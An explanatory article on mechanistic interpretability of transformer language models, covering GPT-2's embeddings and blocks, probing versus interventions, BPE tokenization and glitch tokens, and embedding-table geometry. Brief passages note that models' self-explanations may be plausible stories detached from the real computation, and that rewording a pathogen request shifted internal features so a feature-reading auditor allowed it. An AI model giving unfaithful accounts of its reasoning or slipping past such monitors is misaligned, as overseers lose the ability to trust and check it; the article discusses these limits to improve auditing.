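# Explaining the token embeddings and transformer blocks of language models, and where the methods stop

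## How text passes through a language model, and what counts as explaining it

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. It produces whole answers by repeating this step and appending one piece each time. Almost all current models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use the transformer design, which dates from 2017. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and no engineer writes down what a given number is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the result an "interpretability gap", meaning that people know far more about what these models do than about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its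 internal calculations.

An attention layer computes how much weight each piece of text gives to each earlier piece. These weights can be drawn as a grid over the input text, though how much the grid explains is a separate question. The table of embedding vectors at the model's input and the feed-forward layers have no comparable picture. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reported much less success with feed-forward layers than with attention. Ladner and Althoff (2026) still draw the same contrast in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

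### One short text through GPT-2

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is much weaker than current models but has the same main parts, and its weights are public. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 small in a web browser. One of its examples is the text "Data visualization empowers".

A fixed program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model works with. "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". Each space is part of the token that follows it, and "empowers" is split in two. Each token has an ID number in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries.

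GPT-2 uses the ID to look up one row of the embedding table, a learned matrix with a row of 768 numbers for each token, so "powers" gets the same 768 numbers whatever text surrounds it. The model then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position.

Twelve transformer blocks now update these four vectors in turn. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after block $l$. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, one block is two additions:

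$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The first equation adds the output of the attention layer, which depends on the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, to the vector from the previous block. The second adds the output of the feed-forward layer, which depends only on the vector at this position. Neither layer overwrites the old vector, but a layer can cancel part of it by adding the negative of that part.

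An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. To get them, the head projects the current vector into a "query" and every available vector into a "key", and gives more weight to the positions whose keys match the query. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head takes information from and what it takes are separate calculations, and an attention map displays only the weights $a_{ij}$. Attention is also the only step that carries information from one position to another. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the vector at "powers", so anything it needs to know about "Data" has to reach that position through some attention head.

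The feed-forward layer widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and narrows the result to 768 again. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron, and the layer's output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u} g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Neuron $u$ has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$. The product $x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u$ measures how strongly the residual stream matches the input vector, the function $g$ suppresses most negative values, and the neuron adds its output vector scaled by the result. Explaining the layer neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting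 them overlap.

Both equations leave out normalization. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando and colleagues note that if the standard deviation is treated as a constant, the rest of the operation is linear and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That is why most accounts omit it. But the standard deviation changes between inputs, so the simplification is safest for a single fixed text.

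After the last block and a final normalization, the model multiplies the vector at "powers" by the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks a token, the program appends it, and the calculation starts again with five tokens.

Every layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector, twelve attention outputs and twelve feed-forward outputs. The unembedding is linear, so with normalization held fixed, each of these 25 terms contributes separately to the score of any token. But the terms depend on one another, since what block 5 adds depends on everything that blocks 1 to 4 added. The sum gives the size of each layer's contribution but doesn't explain why the layer made it.

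### Where the parameters are

A parameter is one learned number. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, counts 124,439,808 parameters in GPT-2 small. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

| Part | Size | Parameters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding table | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million | 31% |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 0.8 million | 0.6% |
| Attention, 12 blocks | about 2.4 million each | 28.3 million | 23% |
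| Feed-forward, 12 blocks | about 4.7 million each | 56.7 million | 46% |
| Normalization | scales and shifts | 0.04 million | 0.03% |
| Unembedding | shared with the embedding table | 0 | 0% |

*Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2*, a worked example in code, counts 4,722,432 parameters in one feed-forward layer, from a 768 × 3,072 matrix, a 3,072 × 768 matrix and their bias terms. An attention layer has about half as many parameters, in four 768 × 768 matrices (for queries, keys, values and output).

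The embedding table and the feed-forward layers, which have no natural picture, hold about 77% of the parameters in GPT-2 small. An attention map reflects only part of the remaining quarter, because the weights it displays are computed using only the query and key matrices, which make up about 11% of the model.

GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as its unembedding, so the table counts only once toward the parameter total. *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts* (2026), a post by a programmer who rebuilt GPT-2, describes a version with separate input and output tables and no blocks, which had 77 million parameters. Elhage and colleagues worked out that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because no information moves between positions. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to where the interesting computation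 happens.

Larger models do not have the same proportions as GPT-2. The embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the vectors, while the weights of a block grow with the square of the width, so the table's share falls as models get wider and deeper. The two-to-one ratio of feed-forward to attention weights holds only for this particular design. Barez and colleagues list newer variants, including the grouped-query attention in Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values. In mixture-of-experts layers, each token passes through a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. Both variants increase the ratio of feed-forward to attention weights.

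### Three claims that an explanation can make

Suppose someone reports that GPT-2 "knows" at a certain layer that "empowers" is a verb. This could mean that the property is *readable*, so an observer can recover it from the word's vector at that layer. It could also mean that the property is *used*, so the model's output depends on it. Or it could be part of a claim that certain components are *sufficient* to produce some behaviour without the rest of the model. These claims need different evidence, and much of the confusion in the field comes from presenting evidence for one as evidence for another.

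Researchers usually show that a property is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal vectors. If the probe does much better on new text than always guessing the most common answer, the vectors contain that information. But the probe is not part of the model, so its success doesn't show what later layers do with those vectors.

To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers must intervene by changing an internal value and observing the output. They may delete the value (ablation), replace it with the value from another text (patching), or push the vector in a chosen direction (steering).

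Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a probe can read information from a model's vectors that the model barely uses to predict words. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the context on both sides. From BERT's final vectors, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the more common answer. They then trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Accuracy was this high because the word itself was in the input; with the word hidden, the deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information in the same way, with the word visible, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties they tested, how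 accurately a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much deleting that property reduced BERT's accuracy.

An intervention can also damage more than the information it targets, as this one did. To erase grammatical dependency labels, the method deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that deleting a similar number of random directions hurt BERT even more than the targeted deletion, both for dependency labels and for fine-grained part of speech. With a more careful removal method, they needed to delete only 45 directions for part of speech. Accuracy then fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. So BERT does use part of speech, but removing it does much less damage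 than the original experiment suggested. They did not retest phrase beginnings, but the criticism applies less to that result. Even a blunt deletion changed almost nothing there, which is decent evidence that the final prediction step did not need the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

Showing that a model uses a component still doesn't establish what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once because it disturbs circuits further downstream, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. In language models, the measured effect is often too small instead, because later components partly make up for the loss when researchers ablate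 an attention head.

Researchers mostly make claims of sufficiency about circuits, which are sets of connected components that they hold responsible for a behaviour. They test such a claim by keeping the circuit's components running, neutralizing everything else, and checking whether the behaviour persists. A circuit can pass this test even if another set of components would also produce the behaviour, or if some of its own components are unnecessary.

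Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's vectors predict refusal, then refusal can be read from them, but an earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the vectors and the refusal. If editing the vectors changes how often the model refuses, researchers have shown that the edit has an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against a new kind of attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes this limit in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples.

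Which of these claims an explanation makes depends partly on how it defines "feature". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model's vectors that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on related behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace a feature and leave its meaning to be determined by further evidence. More commonly, the word is used loosely for a direction or unit that stands for one describable property of the input. This looser usage is safer for someone checking an explanation, because it leaves open whether the model uses the feature.

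### What explanations are for, and the order of work

A developer who wants to fix a wrong answer needs to know which internal values the answer depends on. A readable property only gives the developer a place to look. Auditors need more than a place to look. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and they count this among the cases where internal evidence is most needed, even though gathering it takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. But bad internal evidence can be worse than none. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, an auditor reads features about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. After a small change of wording, the dominant features are about workplace culture, and the same auditor allows the request.

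Ordinary users mostly want a reason they can trust, but the easiest method, asking the model, is not enough to provide one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model generates its explanation in a further computation, after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

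The practical work of explaining a model follows the path of the text. It starts with the tokens, because the model receives "empowers" as two tokens, " em" and "powers", and an account that assumes a single vector for the word is wrong from the start. The explainer then examines the rows of the embedding table, which are the same in every context, and the first blocks, where the model has to combine such fragments. In later blocks, the explainer reads the vectors passed between blocks, breaks the feed-forward layers into neurons or learned features, and connects those parts into circuits. Every step yields a candidate account that may be wrong, so it has to be tested by intervening on the model before anyone shows it to a user.

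## Checking how the tokenizer splits text

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the algorithm behind most current tokenizers, determines where GPT-2 divides a word such as "empowers". Engineers run BPE on a sample of text before they train the model. The algorithm starts from single bytes, which for English means single letters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size that the engineers fixed in advance. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, give the rule for merge number $k$ in a form equivalent to

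$$(a_k, b_k) = \arg\max_{a,b}\ \#(ab,\ D_{k-1})$$

where $D_{k-1}$ is the sample after the earlier merges and $\#$ counts how often $a$ stands directly before $b$.

### Replaying the merges

Suppose the sample is "low low lower lowest", with each word handled separately and the spaces left out. At the start, l+o and o+w both occur four times. BPE needs a rule for ties, and here it merges the pair that comes first, l+o.

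| Merge | Count | "low" | "lower" | "lowest" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | l o w | l o w e r | l o w e s t |
| l+o | 4 | lo w | lo w e r | lo w e s t |
| lo+w | 4 | low | low e r | low e s t |
| low+e | 2 | low | lowe r | lowe s t |

After three merges, "lower" consists of "lowe" and "r". An English speaker would divide it into "low" and the ending "er", but the tokenizer merged low+e because that pair occurs twice in the sample and e+r only once.

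To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "slower" becomes s, lowe and r, but "tower" stays in five pieces because the list has no merge for o+w alone. If the tie had gone the other way, o+w would have been the first merge and "tower" would be t, ow, e and r. WordPiece, which BERT uses, chooses merges differently, dividing the count of a pair by the counts of its two parts. On these four words it would start with s+t, because s and t never occur apart.

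Anyone with the merge list can replay these steps and explain exactly why a word was split as it was. Finding out how the split affects the model's answers takes experiments, because the list doesn't contain that information.

### What the split does to the model

An ideal model would give the characters "hello" the same probability whether its vocabulary held "hello" as one token or only "he" and "llo". Lesci and colleagues prove this and then measure how far real models fall short of it, which they call tokenization bias. A plain comparison of words inside and outside the vocabulary would mislead, because the words inside are more common. So they let BPE run past its cutoff, which gives a ranking of the tokens that would have come next. Tokens just before and just after the cutoff are about equally common, but only the earlier ones are in the vocabulary. A sudden jump in probability at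 that point is therefore an effect of the vocabulary. They fit

$$Y(v) = f(k_v) + \psi\, W_v$$

where $Y(v)$ is the average log-probability of the characters in token $v$, $k_v$ is its rank, $f$ is a smooth trend, and $W_v$ is 1 if the token is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The jump $\psi$ is the bias.

The researchers had to train their own models, since developers rarely publish the ranking beyond the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and a 32,000-token vocabulary, average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside, a gap of 2.88. This means the same characters are about 17 times more probable as a single token. With 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The bias was about the same at 340 million parameters, and longer training did not reduce it, so it may not vanish with scale. All these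 models are tiny by current standards, and most of the experiments used only English. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size in a current model is unknown. When someone explains a model by comparing the probabilities of two answers, the difference can partly reflect how many tokens each answer takes.

Most texts can be split in many valid ways because the vocabulary also contains smaller pieces of its longer tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only how the prompt was split and left the trained models unchanged. They gave three chat models the questions from 20 benchmarks, first in the standard split, then in a random finer split, then letter by letter. The table shows the average share of its original performance that each model kept across the benchmarks.

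| Model | Random split | Letter by letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages are surprisingly high, given that these models weren't trained on such splits, but the losses on some tests were large. With random splits, OLMo-2 dropped from 85.4% to 48.4% on a set of easy science questions, and even Qwen lost 16.8 points on a set of pronoun puzzles. The models that did better on the standard split also handled unusual splits better. This suggests that larger current models may handle them better too, though the experiment didn't test this.

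Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, instead produced garbled text such as "haviin gauests" when given a prompt split into letters. Yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly 90.8% of the time, against 92.0% for the chat version. Both versions were close to chance at telling an oddly split word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions process odd splits as typing errors, and that the base model then imitates the errors. Anyone who tries unusual splits on a base model can expect garbled text, whichever word they are investigating.

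The two sets of results are compatible, because Lesci and colleagues measured how readily a model produces a string and Zheng and colleagues measured how well it reads one. The probability that a model produces a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its valid splits, and the number of splits grows exponentially with the text's length. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice the standard split accounts for most of this sum, and much of the rest comes from similar splits, such as those that cut one token in two. The probability of the standard split is therefore usually a reasonable approximation of the probability of the text.

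### Tokens that training barely touched

The toy vocabulary above contains the token "lo", but the tokenized sample never uses it because every "lo" is merged into "low". The token remains in the vocabulary only because it was a step in building "low". If such a token is also missing from the model's tokenized training text, its row in the embedding table gets almost no training. Researchers call these tokens under-trained, and "glitch tokens" when they make a model misbehave.

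Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, accidentally found tokens that GPT models could not reliably repeat. They were grouping the rows of GPT embedding tables into clusters and looking up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same odd strings appeared repeatedly, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated back as "distribute". They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and passed the few thousand failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it returned as "website". They published 141 candidates for stranger failures like that of " SolidGoldMagikarp".

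Three of the 141 are "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", with the consecutive IDs 40240, 40241 and 40242. GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order in which BPE created them, so the shorter two seem to be intermediate steps in building the longest. Other strings are usernames. In the comment thread *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced several of them to a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting one number at a time. OpenAI has not disclosed the tokenizer's sample, but the likely explanation is that it included this forum and the model's training text mostly did not. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) later reported a count consistent with this explanation, in which many of the 141 tokens never occur in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public corpus of web text.

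Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the search into a procedure with three steps:

1. Decode every token into text and encode that text again. If a different token comes back, ordinary text may never produce the original one.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by their weights. In a model with separate input and output tables, an unused token gets no learning signal at the input, and its row often stays short. At the output, training keeps lowering the scores of all unused tokens, which pushes their rows in a similar direction. The closeness of a row to the average of known unused rows then serves as the indicator.
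3. Prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, and keep the tokens that it cannot repeat.

The indicator has to suit the model. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that their odd tokens had the shortest embedding rows, but this was wrong.

*MUTANT* (2025) applied the weight comparison to two versions of a small Llama model. It added dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, averaged their rows, and treated real tokens close to that average as suspicious. The two vocabularies differed only in their last 10%, which held ordinary BPE fragments in one version and multi-word units in the other. The fragments yielded far more suspicious tokens, which makes sense because the last merges are the rarest.

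The largest recent audit, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher numbers. It tested the full vocabularies of ten open models and counted between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens as glitches. But it counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, and between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only on length. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have vocabularies of the same size from the same tokenizer family, yet the 8B model failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878. So these failures depend on the model's ability as well as the tokenizer, and a failed test does not prove that a token is under-trained. *GlitchPatch* also cites user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders cannot inspect those models' weights, so they can only test for glitch tokens by prompting.

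Strange behaviour can also come from words that appear too often in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their prominence there suggests that the model was trained on these words too often.

Removing a bad token is harder than finding it. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produce glitch tokens, about 41% of the glitches in Qwen3.8-27B disappeared, but 6.5% of the normal tokens began to fail, and the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. One deleted merge had produced "rastructure", which the tokenizer needed to build "Infrastructure". Without it, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces that the model could not handle. Their alternative keeps the tokenizer and replaces only the failing token with another split of the same text. In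 the three models where they tried it, splitting into single characters repaired at most 54% of the failures, while searching for the best split of each token repaired 85% to 89%.

### Letters, digits and scripts

Models receive tokens rather than letters, which accounts for only some of their letter-counting errors, although it is a common explanation for a miscounted "r" in "strawberry". In the audit by Tang and colleagues, every model could repeat, spell and count the characters of at least 80% of its vocabulary, so models learn the spelling of most tokens even though each arrives as a bare ID. Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation directly. Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly in 66.5% of single-token words and in 73.5% when each letter was its own token, so more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong after the letters were separated.

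Splitting numbers differently had a bigger effect. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, and the value of a group depends on how many digits follow it. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, giving 1, 000 and 000. This raised accuracy on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no change to the model. Someone who studied only the model's feed-forward layers might have blamed them for errors that came from how the input was split.

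The frequency rule also splits text into more tokens when its script is rare in the tokenizer's sample. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran the same texts in 111 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3. Odia, an Indian language, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters, and Hindi needed more than four times as many. A language's script predicted the number of tokens better than the amount of text available in that language did. Where the vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer falls back on bytes, and one Chinese character takes three bytes. A single token may then be a third of a character, and it makes no sense to explain such a token by assigning it a meaning. Users of these languages also wait longer, and they pay more because providers charge by the token.

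### Checks to run before blaming a layer

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers seldom look for under-trained tokens, and that faults in the vocabulary stay in place through training and deployment. Whoever explains a model's behaviour should therefore do the looking, in roughly this order:

1. Print the IDs and text of every token that the model received, including any markers that a chat program adds. Watch for leading spaces, because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without one.
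2. Decode the IDs and encode the text again. If the IDs change, some other program has given the model a split that its own tokenizer would not produce.
3. Before comparing two texts, check that they have the same number of tokens. Patching usually copies a value between matching positions, and one extra token shifts every position after it.
4. Ask the model to repeat and spell any unusual token. With access to the weights, compare its row with the rows of tokens known to be unused. A wrong character count alone is weak evidence.
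5. Feed the model the same text with the suspect word split differently, and try several splits, since the best one varies from token to token. Re-split a few ordinary words as a control, because odd splits cost some accuracy anyway.

If re-splitting the suspect word removes the error, and re-splitting the ordinary words does not, the model's answer depends on how the suspect word was split. Its tokens may still be well trained, as the digit groups in Llama 3.1 presumably are. If the error remains under every split, it needs another explanation, and the next step is to examine the embedding rows of the tokens involved.

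## Reading the embedding table

*A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) points out that anyone can study the rows of an embedding table without choosing texts to run through the model, because a token's row is the same in every text. The numbers in a single row mean nothing to a reader, so an explainer has to compare the row with other rows or with something people already know about the word.

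### Nearest neighbours

The quickest method lists the tokens whose rows point in the most similar direction. Its usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two rows $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for rows at right angles and −1 for opposite rows. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of "mother", which lies close to "father", and "March", which lies close to "February". A list of a token's nearest neighbours often shows what kind of word the token is, but it doesn't identify the property the neighbours share or give evidence that the model uses that property.

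Whether a given cosine is high depends on the model. Luisto calculated the cosines between tokens in 13 older models. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same for eight newer models in *LLaCO*, a paper about generating text by gradually removing noise. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Mean cosine of two tokens | Standard deviation | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.44 | 0.10 | Luisto |
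| GPT-2 small | 0.27 | 0.05 | Luisto |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.02 | 0.05 | Luisto |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.021 | Jia and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.020 | Jia and colleagues |

A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two token embeddings is below average in BERT-base-uncased, about half a standard deviation above average in GPT-2, and 13 standard deviations above average in Qwen3-8B. Low averages are not limited to large recent models, since RoBERTa-base also has one and is about as old and as small as GPT-2.

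Jia and colleagues drew 4,096 tokens at random from the vocabulary of each of eight models and compared each token with all the others. The mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030 in every model, and at least 94.8% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Close neighbours were few. Depending on the model, a token had on average between 0.4 and 12 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, and the cosine with its nearest neighbour averaged between 0.23 and 0.49. One of the eight is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and its figures are almost the same as Qwen3-8B's, so the models are not fully independent evidence.

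Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly at right angles (their cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016), so the low average is not a sign of learning. The nearest neighbours are more informative. In Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, one of the eight models, the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour is 0.35. For the same number of random directions, about 130,000 in 4,096 dimensions, the formulas that Jia and colleagues derive give about 0.07, so these neighbours do reflect something that the model learned.

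A high average, as in GPT-2, can arise when all rows share a common component. Suppose each row's direction consists of a shared direction with weight $\sqrt{\rho}$ and an individual direction $v_i$ with weight $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Jia and colleagues show that the cosine of two rows is then

$$\cos(i, j) = \rho + (1-\rho)\, v_i \cdot v_j$$

If $\rho$ is 0.27 in GPT-2, two tokens with a cosine of 0.45 have individual directions with a cosine of only 0.25. This correction is rough because real rows contain different amounts of the shared component. But subtracting the average row before comparing tokens is a quick way to check whether a high cosine is specific to the pair.

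Cosine also ignores the length of the rows, while ordinary distance depends on it. Suppose token A has the row (4, 0) and token B has the row (1, 1). The token nearest to the point (1, 0) is A by cosine, because A points in exactly the same direction, but B by distance, because B is 1 away and A is 3 away. Jia and colleagues prove that if any token's row is shrunk far enough, the nearest token by distance will be a different one, as long as some other token has a shorter row. The choice of measure matters most for vectors that are not rows, such as the average of several tokens, because averaging usually produces a shorter vector. If the two measures give different neighbours for such a vector, its length is part of the reason.

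### What makes two rows similar

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the embedding tables of two open models through training, using 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. For each version, they measured the distances between pairs of words in the table and correlated them with distances from another source, such as human ratings of word similarity.

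Neighbours in the final embedding tables are mostly words of the same kind, and words on the same topic are less likely to be close. In Pythia, closeness in the table had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings of similarity, which are high for "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, which are high for "car" and "road". For GloVe, an older set of word vectors that doesn't come from a language model, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

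This structure forms early. In Pythia, agreement with one set of similarity ratings reached roughly its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Agreement with grammatical categories, such as parts of speech and classes of verbs, peaked at around 15% of training and then settled a little lower, though in OLMo the part-of-speech figure kept rising. The rows kept changing long after that, and the words that drew closest together in the later steps were rare technical nouns and their plurals. Both models have separate input and output tables, which resembled each other most at around 15% of training and then diverged, so a finding about one table may not hold for the other.

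Word frequency and random starting values also shape the table, though they have little to do with meaning. Throughout training, words of similar frequency moved closer together, so two words may be neighbours partly because both are rare. Training also starts from random rows, and some of that randomness remains. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting positions. For the tens of thousands of rarer tokens, any neighbour list may partly reflect the starting values, and under-trained tokens are the extreme case. Papadimitriou and Prince studied only English tokens that are whole words, so their results don't cover fragments such as "powers".

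### Projecting words onto a chosen direction

A neighbour list mixes every respect in which words resemble each other. To isolate one of them, an explainer can pick two words that differ in it, such as "big" and "small", and measure how far other words lie along the line between them:

$$s(w) = e_w \cdot \frac{e_{\text{big}} - e_{\text{small}}}{\|e_{\text{big}} - e_{\text{small}}\|}$$

Here $e_w$ is the row of word $w$. In a toy table with two dimensions, let "big" be (3, 1), "small" (1, 1), "elephant" (2.5, 3) and "mouse" (1.2, 3). The direction from "small" to "big" is (1, 0), and projecting onto it gives 2.5 for "elephant" and 1.2 for "mouse". The projection therefore separates the two animals by size, even though they are close neighbours with a cosine of 0.95. *Semantic projection* (2018) used this method to recover people's knowledge of several features of objects from word embeddings.

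The method's weakness is that it produces a ranking from any pair of words. Even the line from "carpet" to "Tuesday" puts animals in order, and a reader who looks long enough may find a theme in it. The line from "small" to "big" also captures every other difference between the two words, including how common they are. Averaging it with the lines of similar pairs, such as "little" and "large", reduces this problem. The resulting ranking must still agree with independent human ratings, and agree more closely than rankings from randomly chosen pairs do. If it doesn't, the direction's name describes only the words that the explainer picked.

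### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

A single coordinate of a token's embedding, such as the 300th of its 768 numbers, generally has no meaning of its own. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0) and a neuron reads it with the weights (3, 4). The neuron receives 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3. If we rotate both vectors by 90 degrees, the embedding becomes (0, 1) and the weights become (−4, 3). The neuron still receives 0 × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 3, even though the token's only nonzero number has moved from the first coordinate to the second.

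The same trick works on a whole model. Let $R$ be any rotation matrix, so that $RR^{\top} = I$. Multiply the embedding table, the position vectors and everything else that a layer adds to the residual stream by $R$. Then multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $R^{\top}$. Each of them computes

$$(xR)(R^{\top}W) = xW$$

so every attention head and neuron receives what it received before, and the output probabilities are identical. The original and the rotated copy compute the same function, although coordinate 300 holds a different mixture in each. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The neurons inside a feed-forward layer are different, because the function $g$ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. Cosines and projections survive a rotation unchanged, so the methods described so far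 don't depend on the axes.

The argument needs some conditions on normalization. Dividing a vector by its length causes no trouble, because rotation preserves length. The learned scale multiplies each coordinate by a different number, so anyone who rotates the model must first merge the scale into the matrix that follows. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. Subtracting the mean from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (0.5, 0.5). Rotating first and then subtracting gives (−0.5, 0.5). One solution is to use only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) in place. The other is to remove the mean in advance from everything the layers add to the stream, so that the subtraction no longer changes anything. Llama and Qwen models don't subtract the mean, so merging the scale is enough for them.

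All this concerns what a model computes, and training may still favour some axes over others. Papadimitriou and Prince cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few oversized coordinates distort distances between vectors but have little influence on the model's behaviour. No coordinate would stand out if training treated all axes alike. A likely cause is Adam, the usual optimizer, which scales the update to each parameter separately and so makes training depend on the choice of axes.

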